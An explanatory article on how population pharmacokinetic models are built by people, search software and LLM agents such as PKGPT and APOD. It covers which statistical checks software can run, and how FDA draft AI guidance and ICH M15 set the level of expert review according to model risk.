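# Expert review of AI-generated drug models: which checks must stay with people

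## How drug models are built, by people and by software

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how a drug enters the blood, spreads through the body and leaves it. A population pharmacokinetic model combines equations for the drug's concentration over time in a group of patients with a statistical description of how those patients differ. Two people who take the same tablets can have very different amounts of drug in their blood, and the model is meant to explain why. *Population Pharmacokinetics* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies seeking approval of a drug, sorts the reasons into intrinsic factors, such as body weight, kidney or liver impairment and genetic variants, and extrinsic ones, such as food and other medicines. Some of these differences are large enough to call for a different dose.

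Companies also use the models to simulate doses that nobody has taken. The agency has approved dosing regimens that no trial had directly evaluated, where the company could justify them and had data linking concentration to effect. A mistake in a model can therefore end up in the dosing advice on a label. Specialists called pharmacometricians have traditionally built these models by hand, over days or weeks. Software can now do much of that work in under an hour.

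### The equations

The simplest model treats the body as one well-stirred tank, or compartment. If a nurse injects a dose at time zero, the concentration t hours later is

C(t) = (Dose / V) × e^(−(CL / V) × t)

Here V is the volume of distribution, the volume that would hold the drug in the body at the measured concentration. It need not match any real space: a drug that binds tightly to tissue leaves little in the blood, and its volume can come out larger than the patient. CL is the clearance, the volume of blood or plasma freed of drug per unit of time, usually in litres per hour. Setting C(t) to half its starting value and solving for t gives the half-life:

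half-life = 0.693 × V / CL

(0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

Hsu, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Using Stochastic Simulation‐Estimation and Automated Model Development to Assess Power and Accuracy*, simulated patients on a 50 mg daily tablet with a volume of 25 L and a clearance of 1.5 L/h, values loosely based on the HIV drug dolutegravir. These values give a half-life of about 11.6 hours. Once the daily doses have built up to a steady level, and if the whole dose reaches the blood, the average concentration is the dose divided by the product of clearance and the dosing interval, or 50 / (1.5 × 24) = 1.39 mg/L. For a given dosing schedule, average exposure therefore depends only on clearance, while volume affects how high the peaks are and how long the drug stays in the body.

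In the same simulation, pregnancy raises clearance by a quarter. This shortens the half-life to 9.2 hours and lowers the average concentration from the same tablet by a fifth, to 1.11 mg/L. A patient characteristic that enters the equations in this way is called a covariate.

Tablets need one more term, because the drug takes time to get from the gut into the blood. With an absorption rate constant ka, a bioavailability F (the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood) and ke as shorthand for CL / V, the curve after one tablet becomes

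C(t) = F × Dose × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t))

Models of many drugs also need a second compartment. The central compartment represents blood and the tissues that exchange drug with it quickly, and the peripheral compartment represents tissues that fill and empty slowly. The intercompartmental clearance, Q, sets the rate of exchange between them. With two compartments, the concentration after an injection falls steeply at first and more slowly later. The number of compartments and the form of absorption and elimination make up the structural model, which is the same for all patients.

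The statistical part of the model builds on the structure. Each patient gets an individual clearance, usually written as the typical value times e^η, where η, called a random effect, is a random number with mean zero. The variance of η, which the software estimates, is the between-patient variability. Even with the right clearance for a patient, predictions will not match measurements exactly, because assays are imprecise, sampling times are recorded incorrectly, or the model itself is slightly wrong. The difference is called the residual error. *Population pharmacokinetic model selection assisted by machine learning* (Sibieude, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) gives its common forms as constant noise, noise proportional to the concentration, or combinations of both.

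### What the fitting software reports

Fitting means adjusting all of these values until the observed concentrations are as probable as possible. The software does this by minimising the objective function value (OFV), which is about minus twice the log-likelihood. An OFV is meaningful only relative to that of a comparable model fitted to the same data. If adding one parameter lowers the OFV by more than 3.84, an improvement that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For a drop of 10.83, the figure is 0.1%. Extra parameters nearly always lower the OFV a little, so modellers often rank candidates by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter.

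After the fit, the software runs the covariance step, which yields standard errors. Roughly, it measures how sharply the OFV rises as each estimate moves away from its best value. A sharper rise means a more precise estimate. If the OFV barely rises, many values fit almost equally well, and the calculation may fail altogether, which is often a sign that the data cannot support the model. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the estimate, expressed as a percentage so that precision can be compared across parameters.

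When a patient has only one or two blood samples, the software has little data, so its estimate for that patient shrinks towards the population average. This effect is called shrinkage. According to the FDA guidance, individual estimates may be less reliable when shrinkage exceeds 20 to 30%.

Identifiability, whether the data can determine a parameter at all, underlies several of these warnings. The model of the 50 mg tablet described earlier uses the absorption constant of 0.75 per hour that Hsu and colleagues used. A second version halves that constant and compensates by raising the volume to 27.4 L and the clearance to 1.64 L/h. One hour after a first tablet, the original predicts 1.02 mg/L and the second version 0.55 mg/L, so an early blood sample would tell them apart. At twelve hours they predict 1.06 and 1.03 mg/L, and the gap keeps closing after that. If a study took all its samples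 from hour twelve onwards, both versions would fit the data about equally well, and more computing could not determine which is right.

Modellers sometimes lack the data to estimate a parameter and use a published value instead. In *Understanding inter-individual variability in pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of aripiprazole in children with tic disorders*, the modellers had no samples from the absorption phase, so they fixed the absorption constant at 1.06 per hour, a value from earlier literature. That is sensible, but a reviewer needs to know that the value came from outside the study's data.

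### Building a model by hand

*Recommended approaches for integration of population pharmacokinetic modelling with precision dosing* recommends writing an analysis plan before any modelling, covering the purpose, the methods, what is already known about the drug and the assumptions. The modeller then plots the data to look for errors and get a first impression of the curve's shape. The standard fitting program is NONMEM. *Model-informed drug discovery and development approaches to inform clinical trial design* credits its development in the 1970s to Stuart Beal and Lewis Sheiner. Monolix and the open-source nlmixr2 are newer alternatives.

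All such programs improve their estimates step by step, so they need starting values. *An automated pipeline to generate initial estimates for population Pharmacokinetic base models* (Huang, Fidler and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sources, which are published values or a rough calculation from a few patients. For an injected drug, dividing the dose by the area under the concentration curve gives a first estimate of clearance. If a starting value is poor, the program can settle on estimates that fit better than any nearby ones but are not the best overall.

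The modeller next chooses the structural model, usually starting with one compartment and moving to two if the fit is poor. According to Sibieude and colleagues, the standard order is then random effects followed by residual error. Covariates typically come last. In the usual stepwise procedure, the modeller adds one covariate at a time, keeps those that lower the OFV enough, and then tries removing each one under a stricter threshold.

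At every stage, the modeller looks at plots. Some compare predicted with observed concentrations. Another, the visual predictive check, uses the model to simulate the study many times and compares the spread of simulated concentrations with the observed spread. The FDA advises using several methods, since a basic plot shows only how well the model describes the data at hand. The modeller also checks whether the estimates make biological sense and, if they don't, returns to an earlier step.

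The procedure has known weaknesses. Li, Sale and colleagues (2024) point out in *pyDarwin machine learning algorithms application and comparison in nonlinear mixed-effect model selection* that it has changed little in nearly fifty years. They call it a greedy search because it starts from a trivial model and takes whichever single step looks best. It can miss two features that help only in combination, because neither improves the model enough alone. Human effort also limits the search, since nobody builds a thousand models by hand to check whether a different sequence of steps would have led to a better one.

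### Searching a library of features

One kind of automation attacks exactly that constraint. The user lists the permitted features in advance, and an algorithm looks for the best combination.

In pyDarwin, the user writes a NONMEM instruction file with gaps and a second file listing the text that can fill each gap. Li and colleagues tried this on 951 drug concentrations from 66 patients. Their instruction file had twenty gaps. One set the number of compartments to one, two or three, and the other nineteen each had two options, such as whether or not weight affects clearance, giving 1,572,864 possible models. They ran all of them to find the best-scoring model, then tested how well faster algorithms could find it.

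One of those was a genetic algorithm. It starts with a random set of 80 models, fits them all, and scores each one as minus twice the log-likelihood, plus 10 points per parameter and 100 points for each technical failure, such as a failed covariance step. It then combines features from the models with better (lower) scores, changes a few features at random, and fits the next 80. Every few rounds it also tries small changes to the best models so far.

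Pharmpy's automated tool follows the manual routine more closely. As Hsu and colleagues set it up, it works through structure, between-patient variability, residual error, variability between occasions in the same patient, and covariates, using a statistical rule for each decision. A third program, mlxModelFinder, uses a search method modeled on ant colonies, in which features of good models become more likely to appear in later rounds. It can also use a machine-learning shortcut to score candidates.

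Each of these tools searches a library of mechanisms and cannot find one that is missing from it, however long the search runs. Li and colleagues state that people decide which hypotheses go into the search and remain responsible for judging biological plausibility, before or after it.

### Agents that write the model

A large language model (LLM) can write the fitting program's code. An LLM agent works in a loop, writing a model, running the fitting software, reading the output and revising the model. The candidate models no longer have to come from a list.

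Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026), in *APOD*, built an agent of this kind on top of Monolix. It gets a one-sentence task that names neither the drug nor a structure, and a few averages from the data. The LLM proposes equations, Monolix fits them, and the LLM receives a summary of the fit, including relative standard errors and shrinkage as signs of identifiability. This loop runs at most ten times.

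The team simulated its test data, so it knew the right answers. On ten datasets of ordinary pharmacokinetics, which mlxModelFinder's library covers well, the agent recovered the true structure in 94% of runs, compared with 98% for mlxModelFinder. On five tumour-growth datasets, the agent recovered it in 100% of runs and mlxModelFinder in 80%. Across all fifteen datasets, the agent's median run took 4 minutes, compared with 57 for mlxModelFinder, mostly because the agent fitted far fewer models. Both tools were worse at identifying which parameters vary between patients, with 70% for the agent and 68% for mlxModelFinder.

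Results depend heavily on the LLM. When Ferrara and colleagues ran the same loop with seven LLMs, structural recovery ranged from 96% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 16% with Mistral Small 3.2, a small model running on local hardware. APOD also leaves out covariates, so it cannot be used to determine whether a patient with failing kidneys needs a lower dose.

### The PKGPT study

Kwack, Kong and colleagues (2026) did include covariates in *PKGPT*, and they compared their agent with a human expert on real data, so their study is unusually useful for working out what a reviewer has to catch.

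PKGPT runs on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and writes code for NONMEM. Before the first fit, a conventional program inspects the concentration curves and recommends one compartment or two. The bar for two is high on purpose: a BIC difference above 20, an early decline at least three times as steep as the late one, and a near-perfect straight-line fit, all at once. After that the LLM takes over and works through five phases:

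1. Get a basic model to run.
2. Check whether its structure is adequate.
3. Simplify it if there are signs of overfitting, meaning that the model has begun to fit noise.
4. Refine the between-patient variability.
5. Test covariates, letting one in if it lowers the OFV by more than 3.84 and keeping it only if removal would raise the OFV by more than 6.63.

The "expert agents" that handle the phases are the same LLM given different instructions. Within a phase, the LLM revises the code after each NONMEM run, using output such as error messages, estimates and shrinkage. It can never return to an earlier phase. Kwack and colleagues added this rule because, during development, phases 2 and 3 kept triggering each other until the budget ran out. As a result, a bad decision in phase 1 can stay in the model to the end.

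The data came from three public datasets that Monolix's makers distribute: warfarin, a blood thinner, with 32 patients; theophylline, an asthma drug, with 12; and tobramycin, an antibiotic given by infusion. The team ran PKGPT three times on each dataset, using a fresh LLM session each time, and a run typically took 20 to 40 minutes. For the main comparison, they used the run that scored best on PKGPT's own quality score, which is purely statistical. This favours the software somewhat, because a user who ran it only once might have got a lower-scoring run.

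The human expert built models in the conventional way, using physiology to guide their structure and choosing covariates based on what pharmacologists already know about the drug. The expert used the same NONMEM version and data files as PKGPT and had no access to its output.

The single expert solution for each dataset is a reference and shouldn't be treated as the truth, because the data came from real patients and there are no true equations to check it against. A second expert could reasonably have made different choices. In the warfarin model, for instance, the expert fixed the between-patient variance of the absorption constant at 0.5 by hand. A difference between PKGPT and the expert is a reason to look closer, but deciding which is wrong requires more information, such as knowledge of the drug or new data.

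Kwack and colleagues also tested only one LLM, and not the most capable one available. They acknowledge that a stronger model might do better on covariates and consistency, and the spread that Ferrara and colleagues found across seven LLMs makes that quite believable. On the other hand, the datasets were small and well known, the model structures were simple (PKGPT handles at most two compartments), and the team expects the gaps to widen on harder problems.

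### Why a good fit is not enough

The central problem for a reviewer is that a model can fit the data well and still be wrong. This is clearest in simulations, where the true model is known.

Hsu and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each of three sampling schedules and used Pharmpy to build a model for each dataset from scratch. They then compared each model's BIC with that of the true model, which had generated the data. Depending on the schedule and the covariate strategy, between 23% and 46% of the automatically built models scored as well as the true one or better. The highest share came from the schedule with the fewest blood samples. None of those models could have been exactly right, because bioavailability in the true model varied from one occasion to the next and Pharmpy's tool could not include that variation.

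It usually made clearance and volume vary together instead, which works well because bioavailability enters the tablet equation only through F / V, and clearance only through CL / V. Halving F therefore gives the same predicted curve as doubling both CL and V. The substitution does hardly any harm when predicting concentrations after tablets, so some of those 23 to 46% are wrong in a way that few prescribers would notice. But if the same model is used to plan an injection, where the whole dose reaches the blood, it will predict swings from one occasion to the next that don't happen. Whether the error matters depends on what the model is for, which the BIC does not reflect.

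Ferrara and colleagues removed most of the diagnostics their agent used and had it choose a model using only a version of the BIC. With the same LLM and data, recovery of the true structure fell from 96% to 88%. That is a modest loss, but it means the agent picked the wrong structure about three times as often. Because they removed several things at once, including the instructions to reason about plausibility, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

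With real patients, the true model is unknown, and a model can score better and still be worse. PKGPT's best tobramycin run had a lower (better) objective function value (OFV) than the expert's model, but its peripheral volume was roughly ten times what is consistent with the drug's known behaviour in the body.

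## Deciding how much expert review a model needs

If a team uses that tobramycin model only to decide when to draw blood in the next study, the inflated volume might lead them to collect a few useless samples, but the same error could harm a patient if a hospital uses the model to set doses. So the company's first task, before any person or agent runs a model, is to write down what the model is for, how much the decision will depend on it, and what happens to patients if the decision is wrong.

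Two regulatory documents describe how to decide how much expert review a model needs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft on AI. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) is the American edition of a guideline by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Model-informed drug development means using computer models and simulations as evidence when developing a drug. The two documents overlap heavily because both take their central ideas from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

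### What to write down before modelling

The company starts with the question of interest, the specific question the model will help answer. "What dose should adults with severe kidney impairment receive?" is specific enough, but "How does the drug behave in the body?" isn't, because nobody could tell from it what would happen if the answer were wrong.

The company next describes the context of use, which is the specific role the model plays in answering the question. Under M15, this description covers the model, the data behind it and any other evidence that bears on the answer, such as clinical trials or animal experiments. The other evidence is included because it determines the model influence, which is how much weight the model's results carry in the decision relative to that evidence. If the model is the only source of support, M15 generally treats its influence as high.

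The last item is the consequence of a wrong decision, which the FDA draft calls "decision consequence". In both documents, it covers the severity and likelihood of harm. The draft adds that the company should judge the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, by considering what would happen if the answer were wrong, however anyone arrived at it. A company therefore can't call the consequence small just because its model is good.

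Model risk is the combination of influence and consequence. The term is slightly misleading because it describes how the model is used rather than the quality of its equations, so a badly built model carries little risk if nobody relies on it.

### The seven steps in the FDA draft

The FDA arranges the work in seven steps. The first three are to define the question, define the context of use and assess the risk. The FDA illustrates these three with two hypothetical products.

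Drug A has a life-threatening side effect, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send them home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

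Drug B comes in vials, and the manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of each one from images. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. Because of this independent check, the agency rates the model's influence as low, which lowers its risk to medium without any change to the AI system.

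In step 4, the company writes a credibility assessment plan, which explains how it will show that the model can be trusted for this particular use. The plan describes the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and training data, and how the company will test the model on data not used to develop it. The agency may ask for very little detail for some low-risk models, while for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more, with stricter performance criteria. If the context of use includes a person working alongside the AI, the agency wants the company to evaluate how well the two perform together. A company that relies on an expert to catch the model's mistakes would therefore need evidence that the expert catches them.

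Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to report the results along with any departures from the plan. In step 7, the company decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the company or the agency finds that it isn't, the company has several ways forward:

- bring in other evidence, so that the model counts for less
- test the model more rigorously, or develop it further with more data
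- add controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- narrow the context of use, or give it up

### The assessment table in M15

M15 puts many of the same elements in a table that the company fills in and shares with the regulator. The table has entries for the question, the context of use, the influence, the consequence and the risk. The company rates the last three as low, medium or high and must justify each rating. If the company wants to use modelling for several questions, FDA recommends a separate table for each.

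The rule for combining the ratings is loose. Two low ratings generally mean low risk and two high ratings mean high risk, but when the ratings differ, the risk "may be driven by the most influential of the two". A use like Drug B's, with low influence and high consequence, could therefore be rated high risk instead of medium, depending on the company's justification.

The table also includes a rating for model impact, which measures how far the modelling strategy departs from what regulators normally expect for that kind of question. For example, replacing an expected clinical study with simulations would raise the impact rating. Impact is easy to confuse with risk, but a conventional analysis can have low impact and still carry high risk.

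At the planning stage, the company also sets technical criteria, the tests that the model and its results must pass for this question, and explains why they suit the level of risk. After the analysis, it summarises how the model performed against them. A team of specialists from the relevant fields then decides whether the results count as evidence.

Evaluation under M15 has three parts. Verification means checking that the code, equations and calculations are correct. Validation compares the model with data and existing knowledge. Applicability assessment determines whether the data and model are adequate for each intended use, so a model can pass for one use and fail for another.

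Higher-risk models need more evaluation, but a model rated low-risk must still meet the ordinary standards of its field. FDA also recommends that a model's structure and parameters agree, where relevant, with what is known about the drug and the body, and it sets no risk threshold for this recommendation. Someone should therefore question a peripheral volume that is ten times too large, even in a low-risk use.

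### Where the two documents stand

ICH adopted the final version of M15, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), on 29 January 2026. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the text had changed little since the consultation draft. The American edition followed in June. M15 took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. In the United States, M15 is a set of recommendations, and a company may use another approach that meets the law.

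FDA issued its AI guidance on 7 January 2025, and it appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. The agency's listing marks it "Not for implementation", so it isn't yet in force even as advice. Bilodeau (2026) reported in the PharmaVoice article *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several officials who led the agency's work on AI left in 2026, but she found no change in policy on companies' use of AI. In the same article, Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who helped write the draft, estimated that even the fastest guidance takes about a year.

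A final version might appear under a different title, because federal agencies have changed their vocabulary. Following an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

### Whether they cover an agent that builds a conventional model

AI can contribute to a drug model in two ways. A neural network might predict a patient's drug concentrations directly, and its output is then the evidence. An agent such as PKGPT instead writes code for NONMEM, which computes the estimates, and ordinary pharmacokinetic equations produce the predictions that a regulator sees.

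M15's list of methods includes population pharmacokinetics and machine learning, and it applies to a population model whether a person or an agent built it. The evaluation also covers how the model was developed, so reviewers can examine the agent's part in the work. Verification concerns "user-generated code", which M15 defines as instructions written by the user of a programming language or software. An agent's code doesn't quite fit that definition, but it would be odd to read this as an exemption, since the company still has to show that the equations and calculations are right.

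FDA's draft guidance on AI is harder to apply. It covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA gives predictive modelling for clinical pharmacokinetics as an example, so the neural network is clearly covered. AI that helps draft the submission is not, because the agency excludes uses that only make operations more efficient, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

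PKGPT falls between these cases. A company could argue that the LLM only wrote code, as a programmer might, and that the evidence came from NONMEM. But the LLM also decided how many compartments the model has and which patient factors it includes, and those decisions can change the recommended dose. Since the exclusion depends on whether the AI affects the reliability of results, the argument for covering such an agent looks stronger. But the agency hasn't settled the question, and neither of its worked examples resembles PKGPT.

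Even if the draft does apply, step 4 fits an agent badly. A company that rents an LLM from a vendor usually can't describe the model's training data or architecture in detail. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that commenters raised related problems in 2025, all of which apply to an LLM that operates NONMEM. The biotechnology lobby group BIO pointed out that companies often lack full access to their vendors' models. The Critical Path Institute asked how the FDA would evaluate generative AI, and the drug lobby group PhRMA asked how it would treat AI that works together with other software.

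It is unclear how often the question comes up. RAPS reported that Fakhouri counted more than 800 submissions with AI components to the agency's drug centre since 2016. She named pharmacometric modelling among the typical uses, but that label could cover either kind of AI. A company with an agent-built model can safely start from M15, which is final and applies whatever the agency decides about the draft's scope. The agency encourages companies that are unsure whether the draft covers them to ask early.

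### One tobramycin model, two uses

Suppose an agent has produced a two-compartment model of tobramycin, and a company is considering using it to choose when to take blood samples in a coming study and to set doses for patients with poor kidney function. Tobramycin leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys, and too much of it can damage the kidneys and hearing.

The ratings below are illustrative and apply the two documents' definitions to an invented case. Neither document prescribes how many experts should review a model or for how long.

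| | Planning blood-sampling times | Setting doses for poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | When should the study draw blood? | What dose should these patients receive? |
| Other evidence | Schedules from earlier studies; spare samples in the plan | Few patients of this kind in the data; no separate trial |
| Model influence | Low to medium | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: less precise estimates | High: toxic doses, or doses too small to treat the infection |
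| Model risk | Low | High |
| Review | One modeller checks the predicted curve and tries a rival model | A pharmacologist, a modeller and a clinician check the kidney effect, the data behind it and the simulated doses |

In the sampling study, the model doesn't set the doses, so a bad model mainly wastes blood and money, though it can waste a fair amount of both. An inflated peripheral volume makes the drug's late decline look slower than it is, and planners might then schedule samples when the real concentration is too low to measure. A modeller can guard against this with little effort by working out the best sampling times under a second plausible model, perhaps one with a smaller peripheral volume. If the two schedules agree, the choice of model hardly matters for this purpose, and if they don't, a few extra samples will cover both.

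Errors matter more when a model is used for dosing. For example, if a patient with healthy kidneys clears the drug at 4 L/h, a patient with poor kidney function clears it at 1 L/h, and both take the standard dose of 240 mg a day, their average concentrations are 2.5 mg/L and 10 mg/L. A model that leaves out kidney function would recommend the same dose for both, exposing the second patient to four times the intended concentration.

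A model that includes kidney function can still get its effect on clearance wrong. Suppose it predicts a clearance of 2 L/h for the patient whose true value is 1 L/h. The dose calculated to reach the target of 2.5 mg/L would be 120 mg a day, but the patient's concentration would average 5 mg/L. If only three of forty patients in the data have poor kidney function, this error might barely affect the overall fit, which depends mostly on the other thirty-seven.

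The reviewers in the second column therefore need to know how many such patients the data contain and how severe their impairment was. They should also ask for a test on independent data, which FDA generally encourages and considers essential for some applications. Any dose simulations the company runs should carry the uncertainty in the estimates through to the predicted concentrations, so that a clinician can see how many patients might reach the toxic range.

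Hospitals often measure tobramycin levels and adjust the dose, which reduces the risk. This monitoring belongs under consequence because it makes a wrong starting dose less likely to cause lasting harm. A company that also used it to lower the rating for model influence would be counting it twice. Blood levels taken after treatment starts provide no independent support for the starting dose, so they don't reduce the model's influence on that dose.

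A team might also build the model for the sampling study, give it a light review, and find a year later that a colleague wants to use it for dosing. The team could easily skip a second review because the equations haven't changed and the first review is on file. But under M15 the dosing question needs its own table, and the team has to restart the applicability assessment, because the first review didn't cover whether the data could support doses for these patients.

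### Can companies rate the risk too low?

All of this depends on how a model's risk is rated. FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk takes "subject matter expertise and judgment", and the company makes the first assessment. The company has a reason to rate the risk low, since a lower rating means less documentation and easier tests. That incentive would grow if FDA accepted a proposal from BIO, described by Al-Faruque, to let companies file neither a credibility plan nor a report for models with little or no risk, because the rating would then determine whether FDA received either document.

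The definitions only partly limit this. M15 specifies what a model's influence rating should generally be when the model is the sole evidence, so it is hard to rate the influence low in that case. The boundary between medium and high is much less clear. The Critical Path Institute asked the agency to clarify its risk matrix, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the draft's examples concern risks to patients, while its scope seems to imply a broader range of risks.

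It is unclear whether companies actually rate too low. Fakhouri, who now works at Parexel, a firm that runs research for drug companies, described the opposite problem to Trang, a health technology reporter. She said that in her experience, companies interpret the agency's guidance as conservatively as possible to avoid risk. This is one person's impression of how companies treat the guidance in general, so it can't rule out ratings that are too low in particular cases. But it suggests that fear of rejection can make companies too cautious.

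The main remedy in both documents is to talk to the regulator early. Under the AI draft, a company would bring its question, context of use, risk rating and proposed tests to the agency before carrying out the plan, and the agency would respond to both the rating and the tests. One route is the agency's paired meeting programme for model-informed drug development. Under M15, the assessment table serves the same purpose. Early discussion lets the regulator challenge a low rating while there is still time to collect more data or plan an independent test.

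Early agreement also makes it harder to change the criteria later. Once a company has told the regulator that its dosing model must predict drug concentrations in a separate group of kidney patients to within a stated margin, it can't quietly drop the test after a poor result. It would have to report and justify the change.

This protection is limited because the meetings are voluntary and the regulator depends largely on the company's own account of the data and other evidence. If the company doesn't mention that only three patients had poor kidney function, the regulator may accept a rating it would otherwise have questioned. The company may also act on many uses of a model, including some plans for blood sampling, without a regulator reviewing them first. In those cases, a colleague from outside the modelling team can rate the influence and consequence without seeing the modellers' ratings,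 then debate any differences with them.

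## What statistical checks software can run, and what they miss

Whatever risk rating the company chooses, the statistical checks, which take the least effort, come first. Fitting software already produces most of the numbers they use, so a program can check thousands of candidate models before a person looks at any. The checks are good at exposing models that the data can't support. Passing them is weaker evidence that a model is sound, because none of them uses any knowledge of the drug or the body.

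### What each check detects

The most basic check is convergence. A fit has converged once further steps barely change the estimates. If the program never reaches that point, the estimates it prints are the values it had when it stopped. A fit can also converge and still be wrong. In one of PKGPT's three theophylline runs, the clearance came out about sixty times as high as in the other two. Kwack and colleagues traced this to poor starting values. That run's objective function value (OFV) was 898, compared with 166 for the best run. Software can look for this kind of error without human help by refitting the model from several starting points and comparing the OFVs.

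A failed covariance step is a warning about the whole model, but it doesn't show which estimate is unreliable. PKGPT's best theophylline model failed this step, yet its clearance was within about 1% of the human expert's and its absorption constant within 9%. Its volume was nearly three times the expert's. A reviewer would have to check each estimate separately to keep the two that look sound and question the volume.

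When the covariance step succeeds, it also shows how the errors in the estimates move together. If two estimates have a correlation close to 1 or −1, the data may determine their ratio or their product but not each value separately. The condition number extends this idea to all the parameters at once. It is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest, and a high value means that the data determine some combination of parameters far less well than others. For two parameters with correlation r, it equals

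(1 + r) / (1 − r)

A correlation of 0.95 between two parameter estimates gives a condition number of 39, and the condition number passes 1,000 only when the correlation reaches about 0.998. With more parameters, the condition number can reveal a problem even when no pairwise correlation is high. For example, three estimates with pairwise correlations of −0.4995 give a condition number of about 1,500.

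Standard errors measure precision on the assumption that the model is right. *Multi-objective optimization in population pharmacokinetic model selection and optimization* (Li, Sale and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, with one to three compartments, using data on the cancer drug DMAG from the earlier pyDarwin study. The clearance estimates ranged from 8.41 to 9.65 L/h, each with a relative standard error of only 5 or 6%. The choice of model therefore changed the clearance estimate by up to 15%, more than twice the standard error of any single estimate.

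Shrinkage compares two measures of how patients differ. The usual formula is

shrinkage = 1 − (standard deviation of the individual η estimates / standard deviation of η in the model)

In PKGPT's theophylline model, the software estimated a between-patient variance of 1.06 for volume. The standard deviation is therefore 1.03, so volumes commonly differ from the typical value by a factor of 2.8. But shrinkage was 85.2%, so the estimates for the twelve individual patients had a standard deviation of only about 0.15, or a factor of 1.16. A plot of those twelve estimates against body weight could look almost flat even if weight strongly affected volume.

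The residuals should scatter around zero at all times. If a modeller fits one compartment to a drug that needs two, the predictions tend to be too low early on, too high in the middle and too low again at the end. The residuals then form a U when plotted against time. PKGPT checks for this pattern and can add a compartment when it finds one. But a U can have other causes. For instance, if a laboratory leaves out late samples that fall below its detection limit, only the higher late values remain, and they can look like the slow decline of a second compartment.

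The visual predictive check often finds problems that the numerical tests don't detect. Li and colleagues ran it on their four DMAG models, simulating the study 1,000 times with each. All four had passed the tests for convergence, covariance step, correlation and condition number, but the one-compartment model predicted the highest and lowest concentrations poorly. A one-compartment model has few parameters, so the data can determine them easily even when the structure is wrong. The two-compartment model did much better over the first 24 hours but not between 25 and 50 hours, and the three-compartment models improved on it.

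All four models predicted the median concentration reasonably well, so a program that checked only the median would have passed them all. A better program could count how often the observed 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles fall outside the simulated range. But a simple count gives a miss at the peak the same weight as a miss two days later, even though the miss at the peak can matter much more if high peaks harm patients.

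### Combining the checks into one score

An automated search needs a way to rank its candidates, so it usually combines the fit and the checks into a single number, often called the fitness. Lower is better. In the earlier pyDarwin study, the 10 points that Li and colleagues added to the OFV for each estimated parameter also applied to variances and residual error terms. The 100-point penalty applied separately to each of four failures:

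- the fit doesn't converge
- the covariance step fails
- the correlation test fails, meaning that any two estimates have a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95
- the condition number exceeds 1,000

The following invented example shows how the penalties can reverse a ranking. Both models converge and pass the covariance and correlation tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| OFV | 2,000 | 1,940 |
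| Estimated parameters | 8 | 10 |
| Penalty for parameters | 80 | 100 |
| Condition number | 300 | 1,010 |
| Penalty for condition number | 0 | 100 |
| Score | 2,080 | 2,140 |

Model B fits better by 60 points. The penalty for its two extra parameters reduces that lead to 40, but the condition number penalty then puts it 60 points behind. Model B would have won with a condition number of 990 instead of 1,010, a difference that hardly matters in practice. A reviewer who sees only the winner could therefore miss a close and possibly better alternative.

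The 10-point penalty per parameter is also a choice. An extra parameter with no real effect would lower the OFV by more than 10 points only about once in 640 tries, so the penalty is much stricter than the common threshold of 3.84. Even so, pyDarwin selected a larger model for DMAG than the original analysts had. Its best model had an OFV of 8,041.27 and a score of 8,201.27. The 160-point difference equals the penalty for the model's sixteen parameters, so the model passed all four technical tests, but its visual predictive check showed that it underpredicted peak concentrations.

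In *Fitness functions for automated population pharmacokinetic modelling*, Huang, Fidler and colleagues tested whether different penalties would help the search recover the correct model more often. In one set of tests, they changed the cutoffs for residual error and for correlation, and the size of the penalty for mild violations. Moving the cutoffs made almost no difference, and changing the mild penalty moved the recovery rates by five percentage points at most. Across all these settings, the search recovered the right structure in 85 to 90% of cases, the right between-patient variability in 76 to 81%, and the right residual error in 77 to 79%.

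Penalties also differ greatly between programs. The open-source package nlmixr2auto adds 10 points by default for a mild violation and 10,000 for a severe one, according to RDocumentation's *penaltyControl*. Hardly any improvement in fit could offset 10,000 points, so a severe violation effectively rules out a model, whereas in pyDarwin a model can offset a failed test by fitting 100 points better. According to Huang's *fitness*, nlmixr2auto's scoring function also returns a separate flag for each type of violation. Those flags are more useful to a reviewer than the total because they show why a model scored poorly.

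Even with a sensible score, a search can fail to find the model that scores best. This happened in *Development and evaluation of nlmixr2auto*, by Huang, Standing and colleagues, where a genetic algorithm wrongly chose a one-compartment model for tobramycin. *A framework for nlmixr2auto*, also by Huang, Standing and colleagues, reports a later test on three datasets, again including tobramycin, in which a genetic algorithm and two other search methods each found the same model as an exhaustive search. That is good evidence that the search works, but it can't show that the best-scoring model is right.

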